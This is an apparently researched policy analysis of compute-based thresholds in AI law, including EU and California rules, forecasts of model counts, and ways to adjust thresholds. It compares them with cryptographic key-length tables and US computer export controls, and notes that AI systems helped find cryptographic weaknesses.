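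| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models within a factor of 10 of the largest run, 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

The counts cover only notable models, meaning publicly known ones that are highly cited, widely used, expensive or otherwise significant. They also treat everything built on one training run as a single model, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 count as one. A regulator who classified each version separately would count more models.

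#### The count so far

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. It estimated that two of the 33, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, exceeded 10^26 FLOP, though it labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. These counts are too early to test a forecast for 2027, but later evidence suggests the median scenario was too high. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than the 4.6 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3, released in February 2025. At the historical rate, the largest run would have grown about tenfold in the 18 months after Grok 3's release.

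Growth in pretraining compute stalled in 2025. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics chips at the start of that year and that a 10^27 FLOP training run would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably many more, for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Training models to reason gave similar improvements to more pretraining, with much less compute.

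You expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. That forecast and the statement by Anthropic's chief architect that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP suggest that the conservative figure of about 10 models is closer to the true count than 30. But developers rarely disclose their totals, and a model with a modest pretraining run can still cross a legal threshold later in its training. Even the conservative scenario has 61 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, so slower growth would postpone the crowding by a few years at most.

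Better algorithms make estimates of training compute less reliable. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates a language model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. In tests on known models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method overestimated the compute of DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model, at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. An official who used this method to find undeclared training runs would suspect the most efficient developers first.

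### Would 10^25 sweep in small developers?

In October 2026 David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft classifies models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

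Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of the leading models. Safety rules carry fixed compliance costs that large companies can absorb more easily than small ones, so the rules could protect established companies from new rivals.

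For now, most developers at this level are not small. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of a 10^25 run at tens of millions of dollars on 2025 hardware. The 33 models on its mid-2025 list came from about a dozen developers, including Google, Meta, Huawei and the oil company Aramco. But a 10^25 threshold already covers well-funded young companies, since the list also includes models from Mistral and Inflection, which were both start-ups. Epoch AI counted about two new models above the threshold every month in 2024.

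Sacks's "eventually" is easier to defend. If a 10^25 run cost $30 million in 2025 and hardware improved 32-fold in ten years, as under Moore's law, the same run would cost about $1 million in 2035, which many small firms could afford.

Their models, however, would be much more capable than today's 10^25 FLOP models. If methods improve 2.5-fold a year, a 10^25 FLOP run ten years from now would be equivalent to one of nearly 10^29 FLOP with 2025 methods, which is more than 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Whether the law should cover such firms depends on whether its threshold is meant to identify the richest developers or a fixed level of danger.

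The hundredfold gap that Sacks objects to also has a use. At 2.5-fold a year, a hundredfold gain takes about five years. Suppose a legislature wanted a fixed threshold to cover models as capable as a 10^27 run of 2026 until the end of 2031. It would have to set the threshold at about 10^25. The drawback is that the law would also cover many weaker models in the first few years.

In Europe, providers can reduce that burden by rebutting the presumption of systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue against the presumption at the same time. A developer whose arguments succeed has some paperwork to do instead of the full set of duties.

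### Old abilities spread while new ones appear

Better training methods let developers with little compute build models with existing abilities, and let leading developers reach new ones. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown call these the access effect and the performance effect.

Suppose a small developer always trains with 10^24 FLOP, while a leader starts at 10^26 and increases its compute 4.6-fold a year. Both use the same methods, whose efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year. After about five years the small developer can match the leader's first model. By then the leader's latest model is equivalent to a run of about 2 × 10^31 FLOP with the original methods. Better methods let the small developer match the leader's old abilities, but they do not narrow the ratio between the two developers.

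A dangerous ability would therefore normally appear first in a leader's model, which any threshold near the frontier covers. Officials could study it before it spread to developers below the threshold, but they might not have long. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that smaller, cheaper models with downloadable weights often match expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. Developers below the threshold may also copy from stronger models or increase their budgets, which the example leaves out.

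Whether the leaders' advantage matters in the long run depends on how people measure ability, as Fogelson and colleagues show mathematically. They compare a frontier developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with a "meek" one whose spending stays constant. Both benefit from the same improvements in hardware and methods. If C is each developer's effective compute, which includes those improvements, the difference in their loss is

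difference = A × (C_meek^(−α) − C_frontier^(−α))

where A and α are constants of the scaling law. Both terms shrink toward zero as effective compute grows, so the difference eventually disappears. The same happens with any measure that has a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test. An unlimited measure usually behaves differently. Under mild conditions, the difference disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

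They illustrate this with two programmers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code at regular intervals and wants as few errors as possible in each stretch of work. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually be almost as good as an expensive one. The other programmer wants the agent to work alone on ever longer tasks. Task length has no maximum, so the more expensive model remains better.

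Guiding a novice through the construction of a known weapon resembles the first programmer's case. Once a model can do it reliably, a better one adds little danger, and the ability will spread to developers with small budgets. A fixed threshold suits this risk poorly because the number of dangerous runs below it keeps growing. Finding software vulnerabilities before defenders do is closer to the second case, since the outcome depends on who has the better model. A threshold that moves with the leading developers would cover much of that risk while they stay ahead.

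These results hold in the long run, but legislatures work on shorter timescales. With α = 0.1 and the growth rates in the example above, the difference in loss between two developers who start level would grow for more than six years before it began to shrink. After 20 years it would still be almost half its peak, and by then the leader's training compute would have grown by a factor of more than 10 trillion, which is hardly plausible. The gap can therefore widen for as long as any current law is likely to stay unrevised, even if it eventually closes in theory.

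### Gains that training compute doesn't record

Some developers reduce the compute they need by starting from a model someone else has trained. Besides distillation, the Center for Data Innovation lists quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits; pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little; and sparse upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model. A law that adds the compute used in the original training run to that used in later modifications, as the FRONTIER Act would, can count all the compute behind a pruned or upcycled model. Distillation is harder to cover because the small model can be trained in a separate run, and a developer who buys the large model's answers through an ordinary customer account may not know how much compute produced them.

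Users can also get better results from a reasoning model by letting it work longer on a problem, with no additional training. For this reason, Epoch AI doesn't estimate the training compute of models such as OpenAI's o1 from their test scores. Longer reasoning is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A model that was harmless when its developer counted the training FLOP could therefore become dangerous once users can afford to run it for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute-threshold regimes and finds that all of them base duties on training compute and none on the compute used for answering.

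## How have other rules coped with falling computing costs?

Two older sets of rules, recommended key lengths for encryption and US export controls on computers, also depend on how much computation people can afford. Key lengths have mostly stayed ahead of attackers, because a wide safety margin adds little burden for users and standards bodies retire old sizes years before anyone is known to have broken them. The export controls kept falling behind, and the US government raised its main limit five times between July 1999 and January 2002, then replaced the unit of measurement in 2006.

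### Why keys have to grow

RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems, depends on the difficulty of factoring large integers. Each user publishes a large number and keeps its two prime factors secret. Anyone who finds those primes can read the user's messages and forge the user's signature. A person can factor 3,127 into 53 × 59 by hand, but a typical RSA key today has 2,048 binary digits (bits), or about 617 decimal digits.

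The fastest published method for such numbers on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, dates from 1988. The time it needs to factor a number n grows roughly as

L(n) = e^(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

This is slower than exponential growth in the number of bits but faster than any polynomial. By this formula, an 896-bit number is about 250,000 times as hard to factor as a 512-bit one. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an unofficial tracking site, calculates that a 2,048-bit number is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one. Nobody has proved that a far faster method is impossible.

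In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul (2001) list 15 developments since the early 1970s that substantially affected the difficulty of factoring or a closely related problem. They estimate that over 25 years, better algorithms helped attackers about as much as faster hardware did. They conclude that anyone choosing a key size for the next 20 years has to allow for both.

### A forecast for every year

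Lenstra and Verheul began with DES, the US encryption standard of 1977, and assumed that businesses could safely rely on it until 1982. Breaking a DES key takes about 500,000 Mips-years, where one Mips-year is a year's work for a VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s. They therefore treated 500,000 Mips-years as out of an attacker's reach in 1982, and made three assumptions about later years:

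- the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months
- attackers' budgets double every ten years
- better algorithms halve the work needed to break a given RSA key every 18 months

The first two assumptions raise the amount of computing an attacker can afford about 200-fold per decade. The third makes each unit of computing about 100 times more effective over the same period. A key is long enough for year y if

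work to factor it with 1999 methods ≥ out-of-reach work in year y × 2^((y − 1999) ÷ 1.5)

Under the first two assumptions, a computation of 2.94 × 10^14 Mips-years would be infeasible in 2020. The allowance for better algorithms doubles this figure every 18 months, which over 21 years multiplies it by 2^14, or about 16,000. The shortest key that meets the condition has 1,881 bits. Without the allowance, the formula gives about 1,380 bits, so expected algorithmic progress accounts for roughly 500 bits of the recommendation.

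Researchers disagreed about how much attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography would improve. This was a newer system than RSA, and one for which nobody had found a much better general attack since 1978. Lenstra and Verheul gave two columns of recommended key lengths for it, one assuming no algorithmic progress and one assuming progress as fast as in attacks on RSA. For 2020, the recommended lengths are 161 and 188 bits. A designer could see that allowing for progress added 27 bits and choose the longer key.

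### How the forecast compares with the records

The table lists recommended minimum sizes and doesn't predict when anyone will factor numbers that large. But its assumptions can be tested. If attackers' abilities had grown at the forecast rate, the delay between the last year a size was recommended and the first public factorization of a number that size would have stayed about the same.

| Key size in bits | Last year listed as adequate | First publicly factored | Delay in years |
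|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1986 | 1999 | 13 |
| 663 | 1990 | 2005 | 15 |
| 768 | 1994 | 2009 | 15 |
| 829 | 1996 | 2020 | 24 |
| 896 | 1998 | 2026 | 28 |

The delay has doubled, so public factoring has progressed more slowly than was assumed in the table. This may be partly because few teams spend ever larger budgets on breaking factoring records.

The latest record suggests that algorithms also improved less than forecast. Weis (2026) reports in *RSA-896* that he factored this 896-bit challenge number on September 19, 2026, with help from the AI model Claude. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years and used existing factoring software that Claude helped adapt for graphics chips.

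The table assumed that better algorithms would cut the work of factoring by a factor of 2^18, or about 262,000, between 1999 and 2026. That would have almost exactly offset the extra difficulty of an 896-bit number, so RSA-896 should have taken about as much work as the 512-bit number factored in 1999, which needed at most 20 years on a single PC of that time. If one modern graphics chip does the work of 1,000 such PCs, factoring RSA-896 actually took 30,000 PC-years, or 1,500 times the forecast. On that assumption, algorithms improved by about 21% a year, not the 59% in the table. The true rate is lower if the chips are faster than assumed, or if the formula overestimates how quickly difficulty grows, as Lenstra and Verheul say it does over long extrapolations.

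Progress was also uneven. The record of February 2020 stood until September 3, 2026, when Eric Lu factored RSA-260 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*), an 862-bit number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Weis's factorization followed 16 days later. By the sieve's formula, the difficulty of the largest factored number rose almost sevenfold in those 16 days, after six and a half years without change. *Is RSA broken?* attributes the jump to faster engineering, with no new mathematics.

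Since the forecast was too pessimistic about factoring, people who followed it used longer keys than they needed. Lenstra and Verheul wanted any error to be in this direction, so they deliberately underestimated the work an attack would take.

### Shocks the table didn't foresee

Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" could make a popular cryptographic system far weaker or even useless, as had happened in the 1980s to a family of systems based on the knapsack problem. A yearly allowance can't account for such a loss of security, and later cases show how fast it can happen.

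#### Discrete logarithms, 2013

Some cryptography relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. For example, 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The discrete logarithm here is 4, the number of 3s multiplied together. Finding it from the remainder is easy with numbers this small but can be infeasible with large ones.

The same problem exists in other number systems, including fields of characteristic 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0. Engineers like these fields because they suit computer hardware, but their elements can be written as polynomials, which are much easier to break into small factors than whole numbers are. In 2013 Antoine Joux and other researchers exploited this with a series of new methods. The record for characteristic 2 had stood at 613 bits since 2005. Between February and May 2013 it rose to 6,168 bits, and the 6,168-bit computation took only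 about 550 core-hours.

Initial estimates of the damage were too low. A 2013 analysis found that the methods had no effect on one system that its designers had rated at 128 bits of security, meaning it would take about 2^128 steps to break. In 2014 Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel estimated the same system's security at about 59 bits, which means more than 10^20 times less work to break it. Fields based on large primes, which most deployed systems used, kept their security. Lenstra and Verheul had limited their elliptic-curve advice to randomly chosen curves over such fields, partly because new results kept breaking special cases.

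#### SIKE, 2022

SIKE was an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. On July 5, 2022, NIST, the US standards agency, advanced it to another round of its selection process. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. The designers had meant that version to be as hard to break as a 128-bit key, which has about 3 × 10^38 possible values.

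The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, 14 years before cryptographers proposed the idea behind SIKE. Longer keys did not solve the problem, since the attack broke even the largest version of SIKE in less than a day.

#### The findings of 2026

Several results in 2026 concerned 1,024-bit RSA, an old key size. Schneier (2026) describes a new implementation of 2007 research on forging signatures without finding the secret primes. It works on signatures that lack the usual formatting, which are rare in practice. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, AI agents working with cryptographers reduced the cost of forging signatures and found a cheaper way to factor keys of this size. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against both methods.

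AI systems also found problems in newer schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate in another NIST selection process. Halving an effective key size of 128 bits cuts the work of an attack from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK wasn't yet a standard, and the selection process is meant to find such weaknesses before a scheme becomes one.

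The most serious news came in December, when US security agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say that their researchers found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models and reported them to the government. That two companies found weaknesses at about the same time suggests that others could soon do so too, so keeping them secret for long would do little good.

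Lenstra and Verheul chose to leave out quantum computers. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that experts once thought breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take tens of millions of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Within several years the estimate fell more than a thousandfold, to 10,000. Nobody has yet built a machine that can do it.

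### What limited the damage

Long keys gave users a large safety margin for relatively little extra computation. A 2,048-bit key is 2.3 times as long as the 896-bit record. By Lenstra and Verheul's rule of thumb, signing with it takes about 12 times as much work and checking a signature about five times as much, but factoring becomes 35 billion times harder. Even if an unexpected advance cut the work of factoring by a factor of a thousand, most users would still be safe.

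Retirement dates took old key sizes out of use before attacks on them became practical. Under the 2001 table, 1,024-bit RSA was adequate until about 2002. NIST disallowed it for new federal signatures after 2013. Anyone who followed NIST's schedule had stopped making such signatures more than 12 years before the 2026 findings. Old devices and neglected software remained at risk.

Current guidance also includes dates. Giry (2020), in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, compares several agencies' minimum key sizes. NIST and the French agency ANSSI accept 2,048-bit RSA until 2030, while the German agency BSI asks for 3,000 bits. Lenstra and Verheul would have asked for 2,493 bits by 2030, which is more cautious than the American and French minimums. According to *Is RSA broken?*, NIST will discourage the use of RSA itself in 2030 and forbid it in 2035.

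A replacement was also ready. NIST began looking for encryption that could resist quantum computers in 2016 and published its first standards in August 2024. The weaknesses announced in December 2026 don't affect these standards either, because they rest on different mathematics. The agencies could therefore tell people to speed up an existing plan. Operators of US national security systems already faced a January 1 deadline (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Replacement still takes even well-prepared organizations months. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing their migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

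The replacement is also uncertain. Several of the new standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November Anthropic told outside experts about a quantum attack on some lattice problems. As the problems get larger, the computation it needs grows much more slowly than for earlier attacks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, finds that the attack currently needs vastly more computation against NIST's standards than the best earlier methods, which are already far from feasible. The group also expects the attack to improve soon.

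CIRG therefore recommends using the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations in hybrids. Google and Cloudflare tested such a hybrid in 2019, pairing SIKE with a conventional method, so their test traffic kept its conventional protection after SIKE failed. CIRG also advises building systems that let operators quickly replace a broken scheme. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards but calls on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections in light of recent AI progress.

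### Export limits that computers outgrew

The US government used export controls to try to keep fast computers away from foreign weapons programs and codebreakers. In the 1990s, officials measured speed in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which they calculated from a machine's arithmetic speed, the length of the numbers it handled and its number of processors. In 1994 the government raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS.

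The next year, it sorted countries into four groups. The third group, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel, was the main subject of later disputes. Exporters needed a license to sell these countries machines above the following limits.

| Announced | Civilian buyers, MTOPS | Military buyers, MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
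| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for almost four years, then rose 27-fold in two and a half.

A 1995 study for the government by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart offered a principle for choosing the limit. It should be no lower than the speed of machines so common that no government can control their sale, and no higher than the speed that important military work requires. A control therefore makes sense only while those common machines are too slow for the military work. As ordinary computers improve, they eventually become fast enough for any particular military use.

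Congress made the limits slower to change. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before shipping machines above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group of countries. The president could raise this level, but the change took effect only 180 days after a report to Congress. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, machines become about a quarter faster in that time. President Clinton announced a level of 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999, and it took effect in January 2000. During the wait, Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded the old level. In October 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days.

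Revising the limits more often did not fix the way they measured computing power. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, called the control system ineffective because the limits applied to individual machines, and a buyer could link many slower computers, each below the limit, into one powerful system. In 2002 the same office found that the administration hadn't adequately justified raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. The administration was raising the limit quickly without carefully assessing what foreign militaries could do with the newly permitted machines.

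In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance:

adjusted peak performance = sum over processors of (weight × 64-bit floating-point operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers, and 0.3 for other processors. The first limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A computer with ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion actual operations per second without a license, while one with vector processors could reach only 0.83 trillion. The weights made the rule stricter for specialized machines and looser for clusters of common chips that officials couldn't control anyway. But the limit was still fixed, and the government has had to raise it repeatedly.

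Improvements in hardware, not algorithms, drove these changes. A better simulation method would have let a foreign laboratory do more with a permitted computer, but neither unit would have reflected the improvement. The limits rose because slower machines had become impossible to control, not because they had become harmless. In the 1970s, American scientists had designed nuclear weapons on computers far slower than the Power Mac G4.

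### Comparing both with AI thresholds

| | Key lengths | Computer exports | AI training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures progress | Researchers, largely through public attacks | Manufacturers and government reviewers | Developers, with outside estimates |
| Who changes the number | Standards agencies, and any user who wants more protection | The president, after a waiting period for some changes | Legislatures or agencies they authorize |
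| Cost of too little protection | Exposed messages and forged signatures | Fast computers in hostile hands | Dangerous models outside the law |
| Cost of too much | Slower encryption | Lost sales | Duties on harmless models |

Cryptography has the best measurements, because anyone can check a claimed factorization by multiplying two numbers. Experts can also assess a more complicated claim quickly when its discoverer shares it. CIRG published its statement 14 days after Anthropic showed several of its members the lattice results. A regulator can't expect the same for AI training, because a company that finds a way to train with less compute has good reason to hide it. Secrecy exists in cryptography too. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that unpublished attacks were many years ahead of public ones, so they never treated the latest public record as the limit of what attackers could do. A regulator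 who sets a compute threshold from published training methods would have to add a similar allowance for unpublished ones.

Incentives also differ. A bank that chooses a longer key protects itself, so it may act before any agency tells it to. An AI developer gains nothing comparable from a lower threshold and may save money by staying just below the existing one. Computer manufacturers were in a similar position and lobbied for higher limits. Officials could at least learn from their complaints when a limit had become too strict, but nobody has the same commercial reason to report that an AI threshold has become too lenient.

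The safety margin is the hardest part of cryptography's approach to copy. The difficulty of an attack rises so steeply with key length that a longer key can add a billionfold margin while slowing users' computers only slightly. A compute threshold must fall in proportion to the margin, so a hundredfold margin requires a threshold a hundred times lower.

A dated schedule is easier to adopt. A legislature could publish a threshold for each of the next ten years, along with the rate of progress it assumed, and let an agency revise later entries as measurements improved. Lenstra and Verheul's forecast shows that such a schedule can be useful even if its rate is wrong, as long as the error is in the safer direction. For AI, the safer direction depends on the threshold's purpose. The legislature should overestimate algorithmic progress if the threshold is meant to flag a dangerous ability, but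 if it is meant to cover only the richest developers, the legislature should overestimate the growth of their budgets.

Correcting the number later can't undo some errors. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once a better method exists, so a new key protects only new messages. A government can't recall an exported computer either, but the machine loses most of its military advantage as faster ones become common. A model with downloadable weights is more like the recorded messages. If a developer releases one that falls below an outdated threshold, people can keep copying and using it after the legislature lowers the threshold.

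## Can a threshold be adjusted fast enough?

If training methods improve steadily, an agency can keep a compute threshold close to its target by measuring the gains and adjusting the threshold every year. A sudden shortcut is harder to correct for, because an agency can't account for a new method before learning that it exists. So far, though, the main obstacle has been inaction. Both laws provide for revising the threshold, but neither the EU nor California had changed its threshold by late November 2026.

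### What the EU and California have done

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, as currently given in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, given developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does so through a delegated act, which needs no new legislation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. The article sets no review date and no method for measuring progress.

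It also leaves unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall, since better algorithms are a reason to lower it and larger training runs are a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding. More efficient chips let more developers afford 10^25 FLOP, but they don't change what a model trained with that much compute can do.

Most of the pressure on the Commission has been to raise the threshold. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's research service, recommended 10^26 because they thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones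 that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 by August 2026 ranged from dozens to about 2,000.

In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The threshold in the official text was still 10^25 in late November. Measuring progress would also take staff, and the EU's model evaluation unit had only 36 people when its enforcement powers began in August (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

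In California, only the Legislature can change the threshold. The California Department of Technology must review the evidence and recommend whether to update the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department accepted public comments until June 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, which tracks these reviews, showed no completed report as of August.

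Earlier drafts let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that authority, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025), as one of several changes that answered opponents' concerns. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to the California Legislature's summary.

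Under the present law, the legislature would still have to pass a bill to act on a recommendation made in January 2027. Most California laws take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, so the threshold would normally change in 2028 at the earliest.

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* objects that a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will miss new models that are just as powerful but need less compute. The annual review may not solve this, because the law requires the department to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the largest training runs grow, that means raising the threshold, which would miss even more of the efficient models.

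### Five ways to move a threshold

| Design | Who measures | What they measure | How long a change takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to amend (EU) | The Commission | Whatever it considers relevant, including better algorithms | Months after a decision, with no deadline for deciding |
| Periodic review (California) | The Department of Technology | New evidence and standards | About a year, if the Legislature agrees |
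| Fixed yearly schedule | Nobody, once the law passes | Nothing, since the law assumes a rate | None, because each new number has a date |
| Relative threshold | Developers, with checks by regulators | The compute of the largest run, or the score of the best model | Little, once a new leader reports its figures |
| Effective compute | Developers or a testing agency | FLOP and the efficiency of the training method | As long as it takes to test a new method |

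A fixed schedule works like the key-length tables in cryptography. It spares the agency a political fight over each revision, but its accuracy depends on the rate of progress it assumes. Erben and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which regulators publish a range of likely future thresholds without committing to them. Developers could then plan their training runs, which typically take two to six months, with those thresholds in mind.

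A relative threshold could be set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. It would rise automatically, but it would give one company influence over everyone else's duties. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is 10^26. If a company then trains a model with 10^28, the threshold rises to 10^27, and the law no longer covers existing models trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. A company could also time its announcements to move the threshold. Erben and colleagues mention both the uncertainty for developers and the incentive for strategic disclosure. They suggest following the overall trend in large runs instead, because a single developer would find it harder to shift.

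Another option is to cover a fixed number of models, such as the 10 to 20 most advanced, the group Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds should identify. A regulator would then know how many inspectors to hire. Ranking models by ability instead of compute would also include a model that was unusually capable for the compute it used. But the regulator would have to test models after training, and a level of ability that put a model at the top one year might not put a model in the top 20 a few years later, even if that level was still dangerous.

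Effective compute tries to include better algorithms in the count itself:

effective compute = FLOP used × efficiency factor

A regulator can multiply a model's training compute by an efficiency factor, which is the compute-equivalent gain over a chosen reference method. If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP using a method five times as efficient as the reference, the model counts as 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The legal threshold can then stay the same while the factor changes.

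### The same five years under each design

A simple example shows how far each design would drift from a fixed level of danger. It makes these assumptions:

- A dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP at the start, and every design starts with a threshold of 10^26.
- The compute needed for that ability falls 2.5-fold a year. In a second scenario, a shortcut in year three cuts it by a further factor of ten, and every developer adopts the shortcut at once.
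- The largest training run starts at 10^27 FLOP and grows fourfold a year, the low end of the range that Erben and colleagues give.
- An agency needs a year to turn a measurement into a new threshold.

The example also assumes that an agency with an open-ended power to amend the threshold waits until the threshold is at least ten times too high, then revises it once. The yearly review and the schedule both aim to keep the threshold at the amount of compute needed for the dangerous ability. The schedule assumes a 2.5-fold gain every year, and the relative threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest run.

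The table shows the ratio of each threshold to its correct level at the end of the year, just after any revision takes effect. A value of 1 means the threshold is exactly right.

| Design | Steady gains, year 3 | Steady gains, year 5 | With shortcut, year 3 | With shortcut, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 16 | 98 | 156 | 977 |
| Power to amend, used late | 16 | 6 | 156 | 6 |
| Yearly review | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 2.5 |
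| Fixed yearly schedule | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Tenth of the largest run | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Effective compute, factor one year old | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 2.5 |

The relative threshold does worst because it rises with the largest run, while the compute needed for the ability falls. The largest run grows fourfold a year and the compute needed shrinks 2.5-fold, so the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed grows tenfold every year. If the largest runs stopped growing, the relative threshold would do exactly as well as the fixed one.

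The schedule works perfectly under steady gains only because the legislature assumed the right rate. If it had assumed 1.5-fold gains a year, the threshold would be 13 times too high after five years. If it had assumed threefold gains, the threshold would be 2.5 times too low and would cover some harmless models. The schedule also never corrects for the shortcut, whereas the yearly review does so a year later.

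An agency that reviews its threshold every year can remove the steady lag by setting the threshold at the level expected to be right at the next review. Erben and colleagues recommend this for thresholds meant to track the largest training runs. If those runs double in size every six months, a review held every six months should set the threshold for the date of the next one. The same approach works when the compute needed falls steadily, but it can't remove the lag after an algorithmic shortcut.

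#### Which models the designs miss

Four hypothetical models illustrate what these gaps mean in year five. The large and small models use current methods and have the dangerous ability. The old-method model uses methods from the start of the period and doesn't have the ability. The very small model has it only because of the shortcut, so its column describes the second scenario. The other columns describe steady gains.

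| Design | Large model, 10^27 FLOP | Small model, 4 × 10^24 | Old-method model, 2 × 10^25 | Very small model, 5 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Covered | Missed | Rightly left out | Missed |
| Power to amend, used late | Covered | Missed | Wrongly covered | Missed |
| Yearly review | Covered | Covered | Wrongly covered | Covered |
| Fixed yearly schedule | Covered | Covered | Wrongly covered | Missed |
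| Tenth of the largest run | Missed | Missed | Rightly left out | Missed |
| Effective compute, factor one year old | Covered | Covered | Rightly left out | Covered |

Lowering a threshold measured in plain FLOP brings in models that used a lot of compute inefficiently, many of which would be years old. Erben and colleagues see this as a reason to lower thresholds only as a last resort, and mention that a lower threshold could apply only to models developed after a certain date. That would exclude old models, but not new ones trained with old methods.

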